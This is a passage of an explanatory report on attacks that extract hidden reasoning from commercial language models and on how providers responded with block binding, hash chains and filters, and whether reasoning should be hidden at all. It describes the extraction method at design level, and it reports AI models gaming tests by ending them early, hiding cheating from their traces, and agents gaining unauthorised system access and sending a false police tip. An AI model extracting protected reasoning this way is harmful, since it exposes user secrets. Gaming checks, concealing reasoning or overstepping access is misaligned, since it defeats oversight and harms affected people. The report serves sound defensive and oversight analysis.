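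The dates are also evidence against linking the Kimi K3 dispute to the campaign against OpenAI. The dispute was already public on 23 July, when Shen reported the researchers' objections, and the campaign peaked over the following days. Any reasoning the operators extracted during that peak came too late to train the disputed version of Kimi K3, although Moonshot could have used it in a later model.

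## How did the companies respond, and do the fixes hold?

By the time the paper came out on 10 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had acknowledged the report, and Panfilov and colleagues could no longer make their attacks work on any of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added further defences and published figures for how well they work. These defences make hidden reasoning much harder to extract, but they can't rule extraction out, because a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it.

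### What changed in August

The team says its attacks stopped working because of changes the companies made after the disclosure. On Snyk's site, Panfilov and colleagues say the companies mostly tightened their checks on returned blocks. One example they give is adding session details to a block so that it passes only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. They don't say which companies did this.

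The failed attacks are good evidence that the published method stopped working, but they show less clearly why. A provider could have rejected the copied blocks, trained the decoder model to refuse, or filtered that model's answers. A more persuasive request might get past a refusal or a filter, but not past a server that rejects the copied blocks.

Anthropic's documentation only partly matches the team's example. In September, Anthropic described a check that ties a block to its conversation, but the check did not run on models released before Claude Fable 5.1, which include every Claude model in the July tests. Something else must have stopped the attack on those models, possibly the restrictions on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones, which Anthropic lists among its existing measures. OpenAI's repair fits the example better. Johnson reported that it stopped users from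 decrypting one conversation's reasoning in another.

Panfilov and colleagues report only that Google acknowledged the disclosure and that the attack then stopped working. Google had told developers they could switch models mid-session and pass the old blocks along, so tying each block to one model would have meant withdrawing an advertised feature. The team doesn't say whether Google did that.

### Tying a block to its owner

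Panfilov and colleagues propose several remedies. The one they call simplest and cheapest is to bind each block to the customer's account. That would have protected the public logs, but it would not have stopped a competitor from extracting a strong model's reasoning about questions the competitor had asked it.

Green had recommended much the same thing in May, and Anthropic has since adopted it for some models. By 1 December, according to Anthropic's support article, Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could read a block only if it came from the same account or a linked one. Anthropic automatically links accounts within an organisation, so colleagues can still continue each other's work. If anyone else sends the block, the server drops it and the conversation continues without it. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are not on the list, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

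Anthropic says the rule is partly for privacy, so that a shared or leaked transcript does not expose the reasoning inside it. It also gives a commercial reason, which is that the rule makes it harder for people banned for distillation to continue on a new account with the transcripts they have collected.

### Tying a block to its conversation

To stop customers from moving blocks between their own conversations, a provider has to tie each block to what came before it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest doing this with a hash, a short string calculated from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one, so a server can check whether a long text has changed by comparing two hashes.

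In the team's scheme, each block contains a hash that depends on the block before it. In slightly simplified notation:

*c*ₙ₊₁ = H(*user* ‖ *session* ‖ H(*t*ₙ ‖ *s*₂) ‖ *s*₁)

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining texts end to end, and *t*ₙ is the reasoning in block *n*. The provider puts the result, *c*ₙ₊₁, in the next block, where the tag covers it so that a customer can't replace it. The salts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are extra strings that make it harder to identify a short trace by hashing guesses.

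If someone copies block 3 out of a session and sends it after a different block, or after none, the server hashes whatever comes before block 3, gets a different value and rejects the block. An attacker could therefore no longer take single blocks from a large collection and decode them one by one.

The chain doesn't stop someone who replays a whole conversation in its original order. The team concedes this but argues that an attacker would need the full session, which makes extraction more expensive and limits the damage from any one stolen block. A company that asks its own questions and saves every response would already have the full session, so the requirement mainly hinders someone who has only fragments of other people's sessions.

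The team also wants servers to reject any block they have already received. Taken literally, this would break normal conversations, because the customer's software resends every earlier block with each new request. The provider would also need a record of used blocks, although it handed the blocks to customers partly to avoid keeping records.

### What strict binding does to ordinary work

Suppose a developer with a new Anthropic account asks Claude Fable 5.1 to find a bug, then to patch it, then to write tests. The three requests produce blocks A, B and C. The table shows how the rules in Anthropic's developer documentation apply to what the developer might do next.

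| The developer's next step | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Adds a fourth request at the end | Fable 5.1 can use all three blocks |
| Goes back to the diagnosis and tries a different patch | Block A still works, and the new branch doesn't need B or C |
| Rewords the first request | All three blocks become invalid |
| Deletes a long file listing that Fable 5.1 read between A and B | A still works, but B and C become invalid |
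| Sends the next request to the cheaper Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 sees the messages but none of the three blocks |
| Returns to Fable 5.1 with the full history | All three blocks work again |

Branching still works because nothing before block A has changed. Panfilov and colleagues warn that strict binding could also break branching. This would happen if the developer's software gave the new branch its own session identifier and the server required the old one. Their chain avoids this because a branch inherits everything up to the point where it splits off.

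Cutting earlier messages is the harder case, because each cut cancels the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic expects these cuts to be the most common reason developers have to change their software.

Panfilov and colleagues would relax the rule for shortened conversations. The server would check that the surviving blocks are still in their original order, but would allow some to be missing. To verify more than that, the provider could build a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of a session's blocks in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. For each session, the provider would store only the top hash, or a few from near the top, and not the reasoning itself. It could later use the stored hashes to confirm that a surviving stretch of the session was genuine.

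Anthropic's solution is to shorten conversations on its own servers. Its software summarises the older messages, keeps the recent ones word for word, and starts the check from the latest summary.

A small edit can invalidate as many blocks as a large one. For example, some programs put the current date in the standing instructions at the top of every request. If such a program rebuilds those instructions after midnight, every block from the day before becomes invalid. Dropping the invalid blocks lets the conversation continue, but the model may have to redo its reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can add significant output.

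The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, Anthropic enforces it by default only on accounts created since 31 August 2026. It started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. The gradual start gave established customers time to adapt, but it also made older accounts more useful to anyone trying to extract reasoning, and there is already a trade in accounts. It can also affect honest developers, whose tools may work on their own older accounts but fail for users with newer ones.

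### Changing who stores the blocks and which models read them

If a provider kept all reasoning on its own servers, the customer would receive only a random reference number and have no block to copy. Panfilov and colleagues say this "fundamentally precludes" replay and extraction, but requires more storage and a more complicated API. Their claim seems too strong, because a stranger can copy a reference number as easily as a block. The server would still have to check who was asking, and the model would still read the stored reasoning. Zero-retention customers couldn't use this arrangement.

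Another option is to reject any block that a different model produced. This would have prevented the use of Haiku 4.5 in the attack on Opus 4.8. But whenever a developer switched models, even to a better one, the new model would lose access to the earlier reasoning.

Anthropic has chosen a one-way version. According to its documentation, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1. A developer who switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 to save money therefore loses the reasoning until they switch back. This restriction suits the problem well because the attack depended on passing reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards. It works only if the newer model has stronger safeguards, so Anthropic has to test that with each release.

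Panfilov and colleagues also suggest watching for accounts that send the same block in many different sessions, and cancelling individual blocks that an attacker seems to have. Ordinary customers would hardly notice either measure. But both depend on spotting the attacker, which is harder when requests are spread over thousands of users, as they were in the July campaign against OpenAI.

### Are the old logs safe?

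None of this binding protects blocks that people published before the fix. Those blocks contain no account or session identifier, so a server can't accept them from their owner without also accepting them from anyone else.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe retiring the old keys as the only retroactive remedy. The provider would encrypt new reasoning with a new key and refuse every block made with an old one. Old blocks in public logs, private archives and stolen backups would become unreadable at once, though any reasoning already decoded would remain exposed. Better-trained models and stricter filters would make the old blocks harder to decode, but a later mistake in either could expose them again.

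Removing the old key causes problems for customers with unfinished work. If a company paused a long agent run in July and resumed it in October, the model would have to continue without its earlier reasoning. The team suggests a transition period in which servers accept both kinds of block and customers can exchange old blocks for new ones after proving that the session was theirs.

Both parts of that suggestion have a weakness. Every block in a public log remains open to attack during the transition, so a period long enough for large customers also gives attackers more time. Old blocks also don't identify their owners, so the provider would have to establish ownership from its other records, and it may have very few of those for zero-retention customers.

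It is unclear whether any provider has retired its keys. Panfilov and colleagues recommend doing so but don't say that anyone has, and Anthropic's support article on the changes doesn't mention it. Fable 5.1 can still read blocks from earlier Claude models, but this doesn't show that the old keys still work, because those models continue to produce new blocks. The team's failed attacks don't show that the old keys were retired, because the team doesn't say whether it tried again with blocks from the old logs. Blocks in logs published before August may therefore still be readable.

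### Anthropic's later defences

In October, Anthropic reported "early evidence" in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data because of its new methods. The binding rules are one part of this defence, and 许 (2026) describes two more in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site.

One is a filter that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. But agents send many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, an agent sending 100 legitimate requests would have a nearly 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

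The other is to make repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Users who keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate filters block, including those blocked by mistake.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It says it gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Anthropic has an interest in publicizing this loss, but turning distillers away does reduce revenue in the short run, because they pay for what they use.

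An experiment that 许 reports helps explain why Anthropic accepted these drawbacks. Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the problems, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. OpenAI's comparison in November supports the same conclusion. The 71.8% score also indicates how much others can still copy when they can't get the full traces, although 许 doesn't say how well the student did before any training on Claude.

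### OpenAI's later defences

On 20 November, OpenAI described a rule much like Anthropic's. According to O'Shei, the API ties reasoning to the messages before it and drops that reasoning if a user or an agent edits any of them. The conversation continues without an error, so developers may not notice that the model has lost the reasoning. OpenAI also checks the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, because a model could put its reasoning there instead of in its answer.

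In internal tests, OpenAI tried to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation and succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes these rates as averages and dates GPT-6 Astra's release to September.

A model that OpenAI released the month after the August repairs revealed its reasoning in 54.0% of attempts, which casts doubt on whether those repairs solved the problem. OpenAI may have tested the model without some of the server checks that protect it in normal use. If so, the result would show how much the protection depended on those checks. If the checks were on, the August repairs left a large gap.

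DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short item that the site labels as machine-generated, credits the improvement to training, filters and isolation between sessions. It also says the success rate for extracting the reasoning a model is producing for the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If these figures are right, reasoning from earlier in the conversation used to be easier to extract than reasoning for the current request, but is now harder.

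An attacker can keep trying, so even a success rate of 0.2% would let some attempts through. If each of the 16,000 suspicious prompts of 24 and 25 July had been an attempt like those in the test, about 8,640 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one. That reduction would probably make the method useless for collecting training data, but one of the 32 successes could still reveal someone's password.

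### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

The drop from 54.0% to 0.2% is a 99.6% reduction, but it can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 90 to 99% because the companies measured different things.

| | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | The share of attempts that succeeded | The amount of reasoning that distillers obtained |
| Where the attempts came from | OpenAI's own test | Outsiders using Claude |
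| What the company compared | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Extraction before and after the new defences |
| What the figure can miss | Methods that OpenAI didn't try | Extraction that Anthropic didn't notice |

*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that by Anthropic's measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. For every million tokens that distillers used to obtain, they might now get anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000.

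Anthropic can't count successful extraction directly, because it has to decide which customers are distillers and which of their attempts worked. Abdullahi (2026) therefore refers to "suspected" extraction in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*. A distiller using a method that Anthropic didn't recognise would not appear in the total, so the total could fall because distillers had disguised their attempts better. It would also fall if Anthropic banned the busiest accounts or distillers moved to another company's models, even if Claude had become no harder to attack.

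OpenAI's test avoids these problems because the company knows what it tried and can check the result against the real trace. But the test can't measure how much reasoning outsiders obtain. If attackers made 270 times as many attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra as against GPT-6 Astra, they would get about as many traces from each.

A fair comparison would need the same attacks on both companies' models, with the same definition of success and the normal safeguards switched on. Each company would also have to let somebody else check the output against its hidden traces.

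### What binding can't prevent

These server checks control which model may read a block, for whom and in which conversation, but not what the model does with the text. A customer who keeps to one account, one model and one conversation passes every check and can still ask the model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

The provider then has to rely on the model to refuse and on filters to catch the cases where it doesn't. Panfilov and colleagues list training models to refuse as future work. Such training can only be so strict, because people have good reasons to ask a model how it reached an answer, and a model that treats every such question as an attack would be less useful.

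A provider could instead delete the reasoning after each answer, and some already offer this. Nobody could extract the reasoning later in the conversation, but the model would also lose it between steps, which is the problem encrypted blocks were meant to solve.

Even deletion doesn't remove the reasoning for the current request, because the model has to read it while writing its answer. The server has nothing to check at that point, because it hasn't yet sent out a block and received it back.

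## Should reasoning be hidden from users at all?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could make extraction pointless by showing customers the reasoning. On Snyk's site, Panfilov and colleagues say the weakness existed only because the providers hid the reasoning but left customers to store it. They add that whether to encrypt reasoning at all "remains open". The providers mainly defend secrecy by arguing that readable reasoning would help others copy dangerous abilities. Critics say customers can't protect their data or supervise their agents without it.

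### Copying abilities without the safeguards

A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack comes from separate training, so a developer that copies the model's abilities can leave the refusals out. In October, Anthropic said developers had released distilled models whose safeguards did not match their abilities. Anthropic also accused Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar warning.

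Withholding only the traces on dangerous subjects would not solve this, because useful and dangerous skills overlap. Repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding its flaws. OpenAI's November comparison of full traces with summaries tested how far such skills carry over. The teacher was a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, and 日本時事新聞 reports the students' scores.

| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning budget, in weighted tokens | Student taught with summaries | Student taught with full traces |
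|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

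ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browser components and similar software. The teacher's work was defensive, but with the largest budget, a student trained on its full traces scored almost ten points higher than one trained on the summaries. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of exact traces can pass on skills that go beyond the original work, even if all of that work was authorised. If that is right, traces from harmless requests can pass on dangerous skills even if the provider refuses every dangerous request.

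But training on summaries also passed on much of the ability. With the largest budget, the student trained on summaries scored 73% as high as the student trained on full traces on ExploitBench, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. A light round of reinforcement learning raised its SEC-bench Pro score from 1.5% to 30.6%, a much bigger gain than with full traces. With a small budget, it scored higher than the other student on ExploitBench, perhaps because full traces teach a model to reason for longer than the budget allows.

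Hiding traces therefore seems to slow copiers rather than stop them. They can also learn from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which show their reasoning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions. A delay may still be useful. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the copying as a national security threat at a time when export controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. People who defend computer systems could also use the extra time to repair them. OpenAI's experiment covers only one student model and doesn't show how long the delay would be.

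### Room to think about harmful subjects

A model may have to work out how someone could misuse the answer to a chemistry question before it can decide whether answering is safe. Panfilov and colleagues accept that this is a problem for anyone who wants reasoning traces to be open. Developers train models to keep harmful details out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning, because training on the trace could make it less useful for monitoring. If customers could read every trace, the provider would have to either let them see those details or train on the traces despite that risk.

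Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 that shows a risk of such training. One model cheated by ending software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given the reasoning caught 95%. Researchers then penalised a different model during training for what it wrote in its traces. It cheated less but did not stop, and its traces no longer mentioned cheating.

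A provider can show customers a trace without training the model to change it, though. In 2025, Anthropic told readers that they could follow the "often fascinating and convoluted" way Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached its answers. A provider could show traces now, with a warning and a filter that removes hazardous passages. The filter would miss some, especially in the garbled shorthand of some GPT traces, and embarrassing traces might eventually tempt the company to train the model to produce more presentable ones. Hiding traces from users removes that temptation, but it didn't stop OpenAI's graders from seeing traces by mistake. The case for hiding hazardous passages is strong, but the case for hiding the rest of the trace is weaker.

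### Data that customers hold but can't inspect

Customers bear the risk of storing reasoning blocks that they can't read or clean. On Snyk's site, Panfilov and colleagues call the resulting privacy violations "undetectable by design". The summary of a reasoning trace can misrepresent it, and customers can't compare the two or check the reasoning they are billed for.

The providers can reply that they have since fixed the privacy problem. They could add that readable traces would have made careless publication of logs worse, because anyone who downloaded a log could have read the passwords in its traces without a decoder model.

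Readable traces would, however, have helped careful developers, who could have searched the reasoning for keys, masked them and published the rest. A provider also seems to have no need to hide a customer's own password from that customer, since it can protect the model's problem-solving methods without doing so.

### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

O'Shei makes a practical argument on behalf of people who run agents. They pay for the reasoning, and although it isn't completely reliable, it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. When they can see less of it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and O'Shei warns that they may then have to clean up damage they could have prevented by stopping the agent earlier.

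Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test records from a database, and the agent mistakes the customer list for test records. The mistake may appear in the trace several steps before the agent issues the command to delete the list, so software that reads the trace could stop the agent in time. Without the trace, the software would have to detect the mistake from the delete command itself, and a summary of the trace may not mention it.

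Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, recounts how in 2026 OpenAI's internal agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, and how Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Winter argues that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. But OpenAI presumably had access to its own agents' traces, and that did not prevent the break-in. Traces can help prevent such incidents only if a person or program reads them in time and acts on them.

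Providers could do this monitoring for their customers. The improvement from 60% to 95% shows that traces are valuable to whoever does the monitoring. A provider can look for general signs of cheating or deception, but unlike the customer, it doesn't know which of the customer's database tables are safe to delete.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested relying less on traces. According to 張 (2026), in *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀*, Nadella called readable reasoning an important but insufficient basis for governance, and argued for systems that run safely even when nobody can fully trust the model. In the database example, the company could keep a backup and require a person to approve deletions. Those precautions make sense even if the traces are readable. They work best against mistakes that somebody has anticipated, so O'Shei's argument still holds for mistakes that nobody has.

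### Research outside the companies

Researchers have lost access to reasoning traces they could once study. Interconnects says prominent early research on reasoning drew on Gemini's traces, which Google showed and then quickly hid, probably for fear of distillation. Panfilov and colleagues write on Snyk's site that safety research on commercial models now proceeds largely without such traces. They want a broad community to contribute to oversight, not just "the few inside the labs".

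Open-weight models give researchers some traces to study, but what they learn may not apply to the strange shorthand in GPT's traces. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning. Anyone who repeated the August study on OpenAI's models without permission would break those rules, even if they never trained a model on the results.

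### Showing some of the reasoning, or showing it later

Some of these concerns call for much less than full disclosure. A provider could meet part of the privacy concern by deleting the reasoning after each turn. Logs of finished turns would then contain no blocks for someone to publish or decode, though an agent's turn can include hundreds of steps, so a log saved partway through could still contain many. Deletion also wouldn't help people who want to check a summary, supervise an agent or study how models reason, and OpenAI tells developers that losing earlier reasoning can lower the quality of a model's answers.

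Giving vetted researchers access would address more of the research concern. OpenAI already vets outside security researchers, and a similar programme could let approved researchers read traces from test tasks, which needn't contain customer data. They could measure how often summaries mislead, which would help customers decide how far to trust the summaries. The provider could limit how many traces each researcher saw, so the programme would be a poor source of training data.

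The provider would still decide which researchers get access and what they see, and it might prefer sympathetic ones. An independent body could choose them instead, provided the company couldn't block unwelcome findings. Customers still couldn't read their own agents' reasoning.

A provider could also let people read the reasoning traces of older models, whose methods are worth less to competitors. Publishing a sample would let many more people study the reasoning, but operators would gain nothing. If the provider's API returned readable traces for new requests to those models, a customer who needed an audit trail could choose an older model and accept weaker performance. The provider should not release the key to blocks already in circulation, because that would expose every password in the public logs.

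The main difficulty is choosing the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so a rule that opened a model's traces when its successor arrived would have opened GPT-6 Astra's in less than three months. Those traces come from the class of model that taught cyber skills in OpenAI's experiment. A skill can stay dangerous long after it loses its commercial value, so the delay would have to depend on what the traces can teach as well as the model's age.

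The smallest change would be to tell users when personal data enters a trace. The provider has the trace in plain text before encrypting it, so it could check for addresses, passwords and keys during normal processing, without keeping a copy. It could then tell users which blocks to delete before sharing a log. A competitor would learn almost nothing from these warnings about how the model reasons.

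Such warnings would sometimes be wrong. In the August scan, the first automated check flagged many blocks that a second check rejected, and customers who get too many false warnings will ignore them. Providers should also keep the warnings out of the log, or they will show a thief which blocks are worth decoding. Warnings wouldn't help anyone verify a summary or supervise an agent, but the arguments about distillation give providers very little reason to refuse to send them.

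### If models stop reasoning in text

A readable trace is useful only if the model does its important reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique in which the model repeats a computation internally instead of writing out each step. According to 張, this improves performance and lowers costs but may hide some or all of the trace, even from OpenAI.

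Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that the company's internal evaluations show models are becoming harder to monitor through their traces, 張 reports. Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). But *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor.

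If this continues, customers will learn less from seeing the traces, but hiding them will also protect less, because a competitor can't learn from steps the model never wrote down. Astra-class models don't seem to have reached that point. When OpenAI's student models had plenty of room to reason, they still learned more from the full Astra-class traces than from the summaries.
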